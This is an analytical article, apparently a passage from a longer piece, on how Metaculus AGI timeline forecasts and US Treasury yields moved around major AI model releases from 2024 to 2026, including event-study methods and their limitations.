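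Metaculus' record on other AI questions suggests that some of its users forecast better than the crowd did. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the post, compared average Brier scores a year before 13 AI questions resolved. The community prediction scored 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The Metaculus Prediction, which is weighted by track record, scored a better 0.107. Thirteen questions are too few to be conclusive, but on this evidence the site's better forecasters could have expected a model that surprised the median forecaster.

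## Reasoning models, GPT-5 and the releases of 2026

The median forecast date for general AI was January 2031 at the start of 2024 and April 2030 in early December 2026, only nine months earlier. In between, it ranged from April 2030 to November 2033. The dated readings fit poorly with some explanations that tie a swing to a famous release, such as the reasoning models of late 2024, GPT-5, or the coding agents that came after it.

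### Medians from late 2024 to December 2026

Most of the readings below come from saved copies of Metaculus pages. Two come from Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, compared the general AI median at the start of 2025 with the median a year later. The July 2025 entry gives only years and comes from an online explainer, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*

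| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2024 | December 11, 2026 | – | Anthony |
| December 22, 2024 | – | January 1, 2032 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| Early 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2027 | 2033 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – | Anthony |
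| August 9, 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | – | Anthony |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| Between November 2025 and mid-March 2026 | November 19, 2027 | August 2033 | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 26 or October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |
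| December 5, 2026 | – | April 29, 2030 | Metaculus |

Accounts of the general AI median at the start of 2025 differ by two years, with some giving July 2031 and others August 2033. July 2031 fits the question's own page, which showed January 2032 just before Christmas 2024 and April 2030 in early 2025. The August 2033 figure is probably from the following winter. It appears on a Metaculus list whose comment counts suggest a date between October 30, 2025 and mid-March 2026. The list shows 568 comments on the weak AGI question, three more than on October 30, and 632 on the general AI question, 18 fewer than in mid-March.

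The November 2030 reading dates from either July or late October 2026, and the difference matters because OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the two. Two pieces of evidence weakly favor July. First, the lower quartile for weak AGI was September 23, 2026, which would have been a month in the past by late October. In the three copies from 2024 and 2025 that show this quartile, it was four to nine months in the future. However, forecasts that haven't been updated can keep a quartile in the past. Second, the general AI question had gained 20 comments since mid-March and would gain 15 more by December 5. An even pace would date the reading to mid-August, which is closer to July, but comments often arrive in bursts.

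The forecast on the parity question hardly changed. Anthony's page showed 97.5% on October 20, 2024 and 96% on November 21, 2025, while the displayed number of forecasters doubled to 2,800.

### o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Labs train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, on September 12, 2024.

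No dated reading of the weak AGI or general AI question is close enough to o1's release to measure a reaction. Over 2024 as a whole, the median forecast for general AI moved almost exactly a year later, so the expected wait stayed at seven years. The wait for weak AGI fell from 2.3 years to 2.0. Any reaction to o1 was therefore small, brief, or offset by something else that year. Andrews and Farboodi include o1 in their event study, but they report their main results for 15 releases as a group.

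OpenAI announced its successor, o3, on December 20, 2024, and released it the following April. The December readings in the table come from one and two days after the announcement. Few people had probably returned to the questions by then, so these readings work better as a baseline than as a measure of the response. In early 2025, the general AI median was April 2030, 21 months earlier than in the December reading.

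This fall required a fairly modest change in probability. On December 22, forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by late July 2027 and a 50% chance by the start of 2032. A straight line between those points gives about 40% by April 2030, so that chance had to rise by about ten percentage points to reach 50%. The number of forecasters grew from 1,437 to 1,499 in the same period. If nobody else had updated, the 62 new forecasters would have held 56% of the weight, enough to cause the whole change.

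On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as o1 on many tests. R1 could have shortened forecasts by showing that another lab could reproduce OpenAI's method within months. If Wiblin's figure of July 2031 dates from the first days of January, six months of the 21-month drop came before R1. The other 15 months could have come before or after R1, because the April 2030 reading has no exact date.

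The heads of AI companies were also making bold forecasts. That January, Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Wiblin also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who put AGI three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. Company leaders see unreleased results, but they also benefit from excitement about their products. A Metaculus user who changed their forecast in those weeks could have been responding to o3's scores, R1, these statements, or all three.

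### The move to later dates in 2025

Wiblin describes a wave of short timelines in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by a swing toward longer ones in the second half of 2025. The Metaculus median also moved later in the second half of the year, but most of the change came before that. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the general AI median moved 43 months later, from April 2030 to November 2033. It had moved 27 of those months by August 9, two days after GPT-5 came out. Wiblin compares July 2031 with November 2033, which leaves out the April 2030 low and so the early part of the change.

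The later median reflected what recent participants thought, rather than stale forecasts. The question had gained 242 forecasters since early 2025, so forecasts made since then held at least 95% of the weight on August 9. But many of these recent participants may never have expected AGI as early as 2030.

Two events in those months might have been expected to shorten forecasts. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April, and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. According to Wiblin, its writers themselves expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than it arrives in the story.

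Wiblin says timelines lengthened partly because training on mathematics and code did not carry over to messier work, where nobody can easily check the result. Many people in the industry had expected that it would, and earlier training in following instructions had carried over to new tasks surprisingly well. But the reasoning models improved a great deal at mathematics and code without becoming able to book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had ruled out one plausible route to very fast progress.

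The need for computing power was another reason. Wiblin reported that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from giving them more time to think. There were enough chips to increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but not from one minute to 100. More reinforcement learning also looked likely to take a lot of computing power, because a model can write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as training a model to predict the next word.

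Evidence of this kind builds up over months, which fits a median that was already moving later before GPT-5. But Wiblin was explaining the mood in the AI industry, not the reasoning of Metaculus users, and had doubts about the explanation even then, because AI companies had repeatedly exhausted one way of improving models and found another. By July 2026, Wiblin's list of the year's main evidence, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), included the finding that extra thinking time had mattered less than people believed. This weakened one of the reasons for the longer forecasts of 2025.

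### GPT-5

Forecasters knew roughly when GPT-5 would arrive. The day after GPT-4 came out, H559 (2023) opened the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* The community's estimate before the question resolved was August 14, 2025, a week after the actual launch on August 7. The main news at launch was therefore how good the model was.

The weak AGI median barely changed at first, moving 13 days earlier between July 18 and August 31, from May 2 to April 19, 2027. The lower quartile moved 12 days later and the upper quartile 27 days later. That window also included the July announcements that experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad results and disappointment with GPT-5 could have offset each other.

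It is also possible that hardly anyone came back to the question. Only 11 people joined it in those six weeks, or about eight a month, compared with an average of 37 a month in 2023 and 2024. If no existing forecaster updated, those 11 held just 13% of the weight. The people who stayed away could then have changed their minds considerably without moving the median.

The general AI median is harder to follow across the launch. The online explainer gives 2033 for July, and the median was July 2032 on August 9. If both figures are right, the median moved at least five months earlier around the launch, whereas a disappointing model should have moved it later. The evidence for this move is weak, because the July figure gives only a year and comes from a secondary source.

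Metaculus forecasts changed more clearly in the autumn. Between August 31 and October 30, the median date for weak AGI moved later by six months. The median for general AI moved later by 11 months between August 9 and October 30, and the passage of time can account for less than three of those months. The upper quartile for general AI moved later by three and a half years, from December 2041 to June 2045. Traders had lowered OpenAI's chances in the leaderboard market during or soon after the launch, but Metaculus users took weeks to move their dates.

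A delayed reaction to GPT-5 or other events that autumn could explain this timing. Wiblin remembers October 2025 as the low point of confidence in AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was publishing interviews about what AI systems still lacked, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Wiblin thought GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend in capabilities, though much of the public considered it a failure.

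### Ryan Greenblatt's update

A model that is on trend can still lengthen the timeline of a forecaster who had expected the trend to speed up. This happened to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast when AI would be able to do all the work of AI research and development.

| Full automation of AI research and development | Greenblatt at the start of 2025 | Greenblatt after GPT-5 |
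|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Between then and the start of 2033 | 25% | 30% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

The near-term probability fell by two-fifths, and half of that loss shifted to the following four years. The median moved only somewhat past the start of 2033, so it didn't reflect most of the change.

Greenblatt relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might raise the horizon to eight hours by about the time GPT-5 came out, which did not happen. The horizon grew faster in 2025, doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. But the data were consistent with a single jump at o3's public release,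 followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

Greenblatt then worked through what full automation by the start of 2029 would require:

- Models would probably have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The horizon would need to double every 96 days to get there, and Greenblatt gave this a chance of about 25%.
- Automating research engineering would probably take well over another year, with a median of around two years.
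- Going from there to all of AI research would take roughly another three to 18 months.

A reader objected that this put too much weight on one model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, which would make it weak evidence of how fast the best systems were improving. In the comments on Redwood Research's site, Greenblatt replied that the update came mostly from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5's release had only prompted the write-up. GPT-5 did contribute to the update, because it probably didn't start from a much better pretrained model, meaning one trained on more text or with more computing power before the reinforcement learning. Greenblatt took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from that kind of scaling.

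The AI Futures Project also published longer timelines that year, for reasons even less connected to GPT-5. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much partly automated research would speed up AI progress, a correction to the model's assumptions that did not depend on any new release.

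### From Gemini 3 to the spring of 2026

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Wiblin credits Opus 4.5 with changing the mood. In December, programmers using it through the coding tool Claude Code began to report that it could complete substantial projects on its own. Karpathy, who had dismissed agents two months earlier, compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

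The Metaculus median kept moving later during those weeks, from June 2033 at the end of October to November 2033 in Wiblin's January figure. By March 15 it had moved 14 months earlier, to September 2032. An event window of two or three weeks around any of the three releases would probably have shown no move toward earlier dates.

The delay is understandable because the benefit of a coding agent becomes clear only after someone has used it on real work, and most people heard about Opus 4.5 from programmers who had done so. The turn could also reflect newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped to shorten Kokotajlo's timelines in the first quarter of 2026. No reading between January and mid-March shows when the Metaculus median started to fall.

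Published summaries lagged further behind. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both dates two years later than a year before. In a RAND study written in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues said that forecasts like those on Metaculus had fallen to five years from 2025. That matches the median of early 2025, but the median had moved about three years later by the time the study appeared.

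### The second half of 2026

The next reading, from late July or late October, was November 2030, 22 months earlier than in March. It is the largest move toward earlier dates between consecutive readings in the table, and no single release accounts for it. In July, Wiblin described several kinds of evidence that had built up since the winter:

- METR's time horizon had been doubling about every four months since mid-2024, faster than the 170 days that Greenblatt had expected after GPT-5. The best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours.
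- Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large jump on the company's internal measure of capabilities.
- Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, which suggested that businesses were getting real value from its models.
- An OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

Wiblin thought each of these was weaker evidence than it first appeared. METR's tasks are cleanly specified software problems, which is where AI is strongest. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 12-hour horizon always completes about a third of 12-hour tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, rather than succeeding half the time on every task. Even so, several different kinds of evidence mostly supported the same conclusion.

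Most of the change in the forecast for general AI came from people giving up late dates. Between October 30, 2025 and the reading of November 2030, the lower quartile moved only six and a half months earlier, from October 2028 to March 2028, while the upper quartile moved from June 2045 to October 2036. Linear interpolation between the quartiles puts the chance of arrival by mid-October 2028 at about 30%, up from 25%, and the chance of arrival after October 2036 at 25%, down from about 43%. Forecasters who already expected AGI soon had less reason to move, and the AI Futures Project reported in August that its timelines had shortened only slightly.

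The weak AGI median hardly changed in the same period, moving from October 2027 in late October 2025 to September 2027 in the 2026 reading. The gap between the two medians shrank from 68 months to 38. The small change in the weak AGI median makes sense if only the Atari test is still unmet on that question, since progress in coding doesn't settle that test.

New models also arrived sooner than some forecasters expected. Only 15 people forecast on a Metaculus question from autumn 2025, listed on H559's page, about when GPT-6 would be released. Their median date was May 2027, with a lower quartile of November 11, 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An early release is a reason to expect later milestones sooner too, regardless of the model's capabilities.

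By December 5, the general AI median had moved another six months earlier, to April 29, 2030. The date of the previous reading is uncertain, but on either possible date, the AI proofs of famous open problems in mathematics that November, including the Riemann hypothesis, came between the two readings. If the previous reading dates from July, GPT-6 Astra also launched between them.

Six months is a small change for such remarkable results, equivalent to the chance of general AI by the end of April 2030 rising from about 45% to 50%. One likely reason the change was small is that none of the question's four tests involves research mathematics, and the robotics test probably determines the date for many forecasters. In September 2025, a list on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a median of April 2029 for an AI passing a long adversarial Turing test, three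 to four years before the general AI median at the time, although only 174 people had forecast on it.

The proofs could still move forecasts earlier indirectly, by suggesting that AI will soon speed up research in general, including robotics. The AI Futures Project's November update, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, is consistent with this reasoning. By December, Metaculus users had added that update to the general AI question's list of key factors. Some of them may have moved their dates because Kokotajlo's group had moved its own, so the two revisions are not fully independent evidence.

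## What event studies find

Many people assume that forecasts react quickly to major AI releases. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that prediction markets often move rapidly toward shorter timelines after them. Saved readings of a Metaculus median rarely show what happened around any one release, because they are often weeks or months apart. Event studies can test the claim because they use daily data and combine many releases. Over the releases of 2023 and 2024, forecasts on the weak AGI question fit the claim, but those on the general AI question did not.

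The evidence comes from two economics papers that are mainly about the bond market. Andrews and Farboodi have published several versions of their paper, with different lists of releases and partly different results. Björkegren extended their work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| | September 2025 version | Björkegren, January 2026 | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
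| Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek | The same five, plus Meta, Alibaba and Mistral | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI |
| Period | 2023 and 2024 | November 2022 to August 2025 | November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Events in the main analysis | 15 dates | 47 models | 30 dates |
| Metaculus questions | Weak AGI and general AI | General AI | General AI and parity |
| Window for forecasts, on each side | 15 calendar days | 15 business days | 15 trading days |

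### How the method works

An event study starts with a rule for choosing events. Without one, an analyst might pick the releases people remember, and people may remember a release because forecasts jumped after it. For the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi used the major updates to the flagship models of four labs. Each lab had a model in the top ten of the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena) in more than 60% of the snapshots checked, and no other lab reached 40%.

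Even with a rule, the list depends on judgment. The September 2025 version dated o1 to December 5, 2024, when OpenAI released the full model, while the July 2026 version used September 12, the date of the preview. The later list includes o3-mini but not o3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Claude Opus 4.5, which Wiblin credits with changing the mood at the end of 2025.

The analyst then measures how much a forecast or price changed over an event window. A typical window runs from 15 trading days (about three weeks) before the release to 15 trading days after it. It starts before the release because information about a model often gets out early. A longer window captures more leaks and late reactions, but also more unrelated news.

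A forecast that changes constantly will change around the time of most releases by chance. To see how large a change chance can produce, the analyst repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time using as many random placebo dates as there are release dates. In the July 2026 version, each draw also had the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real list, because releases had become much more frequent. Of the 30 release dates, 16 fell in 2025.

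If β is the change around the real releases and β* is the change in one of R placebo draws, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × min[(1 + number of draws with β* < β) / (R + 1), (1 + number of draws with β* > β) / (R + 1)].

Andrews and Farboodi used 5,000 draws. If 50 of them showed a larger fall than the real releases did, the p-value would be 2 × 51/5,001, or about 0.02. A result that extreme would occur about 2% of the time if releases had no effect and their dates were as good as random within each year. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The dates may not be random, though, since a lab may rush out a model because a rival has just released one.

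Simple before-and-after comparisons fail when releases are close together. Suppose every release lowers some figure by 2 on the day itself and by 1 on the next day, and two labs release models on consecutive days. The figure falls by 2, then by 3, then by 1. A window around either release shows a fall of 6, twice the true effect of one release. Björkegren dealt with this by using a regression, which Andrews and Farboodi adopted for their July 2026 version:

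Δy_t = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j · 1{t = τ + j} + ε_t

Δy_t is the change in the figure on day t. The sums run over every release date τ and every day j of the window, for example from −15 to 15. The term 1{t = τ + j} equals 1 if day t is j days after τ, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient α_j is the typical change j days after a release, and ε_t stands for everything else that affected the figure that day.

In the example, the three days give the equations α_0 = −2, α_0 + α_1 = −3 and α_1 = −1, so the regression recovers the true effects. The cumulative change through day l is the sum of the coefficients from the start of the window, β_l = α_−15 + … + α_l.

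The regression assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of different releases add up. If GPT-4 mattered far more than Grok 1.5, the estimate for one day of the window could include effects that belong to other days.

### Forecasts around releases

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi compared the median change across the releases of 2023 and 2024 with placebo draws, without using a regression. An earlier draft, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), used averages for bond yields, but a single extreme event can dominate an average of so few events.

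On the weak AGI question, the whole forecast distribution shifted toward earlier dates around the typical release. The shifts in the median and lower quartile were statistically significant, and the shift in the upper quartile was marginally significant. The lower quartile began to move well before the release date, perhaps because some forecasters were reacting to leaks and announcements.

Forecast dates for the general AI question showed no clear change. If anything, they moved later, though mostly by amounts that could easily arise by chance. Andrews and Farboodi suggested that forecasters saw the new models as informative about weak AGI but thought general AI required more fundamental progress. This is plausible because the general AI question also requires robotic abilities.

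A surge of new forecasters around releases could also explain part of the difference, since placebo dates account only for steady growth in the number of forecasters. The weak AGI forecast moved more around releases than on random dates, but the test does not identify whose forecasts moved it.

In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi instead used the general AI forecast to sort the 30 release dates by the direction in which the median moved over the window. They counted 17 faster releases and 13 slower ones. If a coin toss had decided each label, a split at least this uneven would occur about 58% of the time. The count is therefore no evidence that releases usually bring the general AI date closer, and they don't present it as such. There were five faster releases and two slower ones through the end of 2023, three and four in 2024, and nine and seven in 2025.

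Forecasts on the parity question were more favorable to AI. The probability of parity before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that even the slower releases were good news by this measure, though less so than the faster ones. But the forecast did not move around nine releases in each group. It rose around seven of the other faster releases and three of the other slower ones, and fell around one in each group.

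Most of the zeros occurred because the forecast had almost no room to rise. It was consistently above 95% by fall 2023, so nearly all of the difference between the groups comes from the releases of 2022 and 2023. Five of the 17 faster releases and two of the 13 slower ones came in those years, so the comparison depends on seven dates. If those seven releases accounted for the entire rise, it averaged about 4.4 points for the faster ones and 3.3 points for the slower ones. Those averages are proportionally closer than the overall averages of 1.3 and 0.5.

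The parity question also lacks a placebo comparison. Its forecast rose after ChatGPT's release until it leveled off in 2023, so windows around random dates in those months would probably have shown increases too.

Björkegren compared 23 open-weight models with 24 closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The general AI forecast shifted by similar amounts around the releases of both kinds. This is surprising if forecasters were reacting to each model's abilities, because the open models tended to be further behind the best systems of the time.

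This may be because some open and closed models came out within days of each other, so their event windows overlap. On Björkegren's list, the closed model o1 came out on December 5, 2024, and the open model Llama 3.3 came out the next day. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. Any change in the forecast during those weeks counts almost equally for both models, whichever one caused it.

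### Bond yields around the same releases

Metaculus users have no money at stake, so it would be useful to know whether people with money at stake react to the same releases. Polymarket's AGI contracts are traded too little to show this. US government bonds (Treasuries) trade in one of the world's most liquid markets, and their prices depend on what investors expect of the economy over the coming decades.

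A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid. When investors want a bond more, its price rises and its yield falls. Economists measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Andrews and Farboodi used ordinary Treasuries that mature in one to 30 years and inflation-protected ones (TIPS), whose yields are closer to real interest rates.

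Across all 30 releases, average yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around the faster releases. Around the slower ones, yields on ordinary Treasuries fell by small amounts that could easily be due to chance.

The table shows the p-values for each group, corrected for testing 12 series at once, since one could look significant by luck. The shift test also checks whether the results could be due to chance. It keeps the release dates fixed and slides the yield data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days, so it doesn't assume that labs choose their dates independently of one another.

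| Releases | Placebo dates, 15-day window | Placebo dates, 30-day window | Shift test, 15-day window | Shift test, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is stronger for the 15-day window than for the 30-day one, which includes more unrelated news. The shift test requires 199 trading days of data after each release, so it excludes the eight release dates after July 7, 2025, including GPT-5's.

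A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for another do not prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi made a more direct comparison by ranking the 30 releases twice, once by how far the general AI median moved and once by how far yields moved. The correlation between the rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and around 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.55 for 15-year Treasuries and 0.59 for 20-year ones, with 15 trading days on each side of a release. Both correlations were highly significant. The further the general AI median moved toward the present around a release, the more yields tended to fall.

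The link was weaker for short-term bonds, at 0.20 for one-year Treasuries. Extending the yield window to 30 trading days also weakened it, to 0.18 for the 15-year bonds and 0.17 for the 20-year bonds, neither of which was significant. The extra noise in a longer window could hide a real response to AI news, but the result clearly depends on the window's length.

Björkegren, by contrast, found no consistent difference in yields between releases around which the forecast date for general AI moved earlier and those around which it moved later. Yields did differ between open and closed models. By 15 trading days after a release, the yield on 30-year Treasuries had fallen about 18 basis points relative to its trend if the model was closed and risen about 13 if it was open. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

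The two papers may be compatible, because the main sample in the July 2026 version includes only labs with closed flagship models. If bond yields move in opposite directions after open and closed releases, mixing the two could hide a link between yields and forecasts. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant. Björkegren looked at closed models separately and found a hint that yields fell more when the general AI date moved earlier, but the estimate was extremely imprecise.

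Bond yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed releases, while AGI forecasts shifted similarly around both. This makes it harder to use bonds to check the forecasts. If both results hold, bond investors were reacting to something other than when AGI would arrive, such as who would profit from AI.

Stock prices provide little evidence either way. Around both faster and slower releases, Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 mostly moved as they did around placebo dates, even though Nvidia sells chips to several of the leading labs and its share price might be expected to respond to good news about AI.

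### Why falling yields are a puzzle

Simple economic theory predicts that yields will rise when people come to expect powerful AI sooner. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future, or if they fear that AI will kill everyone before they can spend the money. When people want to save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

In the simplified model that Andrews and Farboodi use, and leaving out influences other than AI, the real yield on a bond that pays out in h years is roughly

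yield ≈ ρ + γμ + δ − ½γ²hσ².

Here ρ measures people's impatience, μ is the expected growth rate of consumption, σ² is the uncertainty about that rate, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The term δ is the annual probability of an event after which money no longer matters, which could be human extinction or an economy without scarcity. Either would affect bond prices in the same way, because a bond would be worthless to its holder.

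If γ is 2 and expected growth rises from 2% to 3% a year, the yield rises by two percentage points. If δ rises by one percentage point, so does the yield. Greater uncertainty lowers yields because people save more as a precaution. In the formula, that effect grows with the horizon h, so it should be larger for longer bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell by roughly the same amount across long horizons, which is evidence against uncertainty as the main cause.

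The remaining explanations are lower expected growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. According to the model, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi describe the estimates as surprisingly large, which is a reason to doubt the model. It is also hard to see why increasingly capable AI models would convince investors that AI matters less and less.

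Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* concludes that investors take the possibility seriously, since otherwise AI releases would not move government bonds. The economics blog Marginal Revolution drew the opposite conclusion from the same result, introducing the paper's abstract by answering the title's question with "No".

Several other explanations allow yields to fall while investors become more optimistic about AI:

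- AI could shift wealth toward people who own stocks. Those who rely on wages and hold safe bonds would then expect to be poorer and would save more, even though the economy as a whole grew faster. Maresca has built a model of this kind.
- Gains from AI could go mainly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income. Their extra savings would push interest rates down.
- Faster growth could improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question the idea that investors had lowered their growth expectations, and they have proposed this explanation with the economist Hanno Lustig.

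Andrews and Farboodi could test only the last of these. If Treasuries had become safer, the cost of insurance against a US government default should have fallen, but it mostly moved as it did around placebo dates. Corporate bond yields also fell around faster releases, and the gap between them and Treasury yields did not widen, as it might have if only the government's credit had improved. But AI news can also change how risky companies look, so the gap is hard to interpret.

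Good news about AI may also make companies want to borrow and invest more. This would raise yields, so it can't explain why they fell, but it may have made the fall smaller.

None of these explanations makes clear why yields fell around faster releases but did not rise around slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases were disappointing only by the standard of one Metaculus question, and they cite the parity forecast, which rose around both groups. That comparison depends largely on seven early releases, so it provides little evidence about the 23 releases of 2024 and 2025.

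### Few events and other news

With 30 dates, a few unusual weeks can strongly influence the results. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. A banking crisis sends investors into government bonds, which lowers yields regardless of any AI release. Leaving out any single date did not change the July 2026 results much. With two or three dates left out, yields still fell around faster releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer significant.

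Yields fell around faster releases in each of three periods, up to the end of 2023, in 2024 and in 2025. Yields around slower releases fell in some periods and rose in others, which is not surprising since one period had only two such releases.

Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether labs happened to release models around other events that move bonds. They drew placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, retail sales reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences. The fall around faster releases remained significant for long-term bonds in every case. It also remained when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. These checks make a coincidence of timing less likely but can't rule it out.

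In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields tended to fall around releases, but that the moves were no larger than usual. They had expected unusually large moves in either direction. Investors did not seem to learn more about the economy's future in those weeks than in others, which raises doubts about how much news a release brings.

### Leaks and slow updates

Some people can use a model before its release. The evaluation group METR had a version of GPT-4.5 for seven days before the public did, and the US and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release. An event study misses any reaction before its window opens.

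Early access may explain why yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release. But for that to be true, a small number of testers, many bound by confidentiality agreements, would have to influence a very large market. Something else could have been moving yields, and a chart that averages many releases doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other reactions come late. The large sell-off of Nvidia shares that people attributed to DeepSeek's R1 came a week after the model's release. A 15-day window covers that delay, but some delays on Metaculus are longer. After GPT-5's release, for example, the median forecasts there did not shift clearly to later dates until the autumn. Andrews and Farboodi expected Metaculus forecasts to adjust more slowly than market prices because Metaculus is not a betting market.

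A late reaction can count toward the wrong model. GPT-5's 15-day window closed on August 28, 2025, and the window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened around September 8. If forecasters took six weeks to decide that GPT-5 had disappointed them, the study would count their updates as a reaction to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The label for GPT-5 would then depend on the few forecasters who had updated in August.

### Crowded windows in 2025

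Each of the 16 release dates in 2025 has a window of 31 trading days, including the release day. The windows total 496 days in a year with about 250 trading days, so the average trading day fell in about two of them. With windows of 30 trading days on each side of the release, it fell in nearly four. Very little of the year was left as a normal period for comparison.

The regression can separate the overlapping effects of releases on yields if its assumptions hold. The "faster" and "slower" labels depend only on the before-and-after change in the Metaculus median, so they can't separate releases that came out close together. xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 on November 18. Their windows share 30 of 31 days, so the two releases will almost always get the same label. The same problem affects Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out two days apart, and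 Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, which came out one day apart.

These near-duplicates also affect the correlation between forecasts and yields. The test assumes that any order of the 30 releases is equally likely, but two releases a day apart have almost the same changes in forecasts and yields, so counting both is a little like counting one observation twice. The correlations of 0.55 and 0.59 may be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than 30 separate events would provide.

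The windows also overlap with releases of models that are not on the list. R1 came out ten days before Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed Gemini 3 by six days. Any reaction to R1, o3 or Opus 4.5 falls within the window of a model that probably attracted less attention or had less effect on how people saw AI. A "faster" label for GPT-4.1 might therefore be due more to o3 than to GPT-4.1.

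### What the faster and slower labels measure

The labels record only the direction of a change. A release counts as faster whether the median moved one day or one year earlier around it. Andrews and Farboodi reported a nonzero change around all 30 releases, so every release fell into one group or the other, however small the change. The rank correlation also reflects the sizes of the changes.

Each label also has the problems of the median it is based on. Because of recency weighting, a few dozen active forecasters can decide the label, even if none of them has changed their mind. If forecasters keep expecting the same wait and update regularly, the median date moves about six weeks later over a window of 30 trading days, so a model that changed nobody's mind would count as slower. If nobody updates, the date hardly moves, and a single active user could determine the label.

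Splitting the releases by the lower or upper quartile of the forecast gave similar results for yields, so the use of the median is probably not the problem. But the quartiles come from the same weighted crowd. The July 2026 version doesn't include a split based on the weak AGI question, which would be more informative because that was the question whose forecasts moved significantly around the 2023 and 2024 releases.

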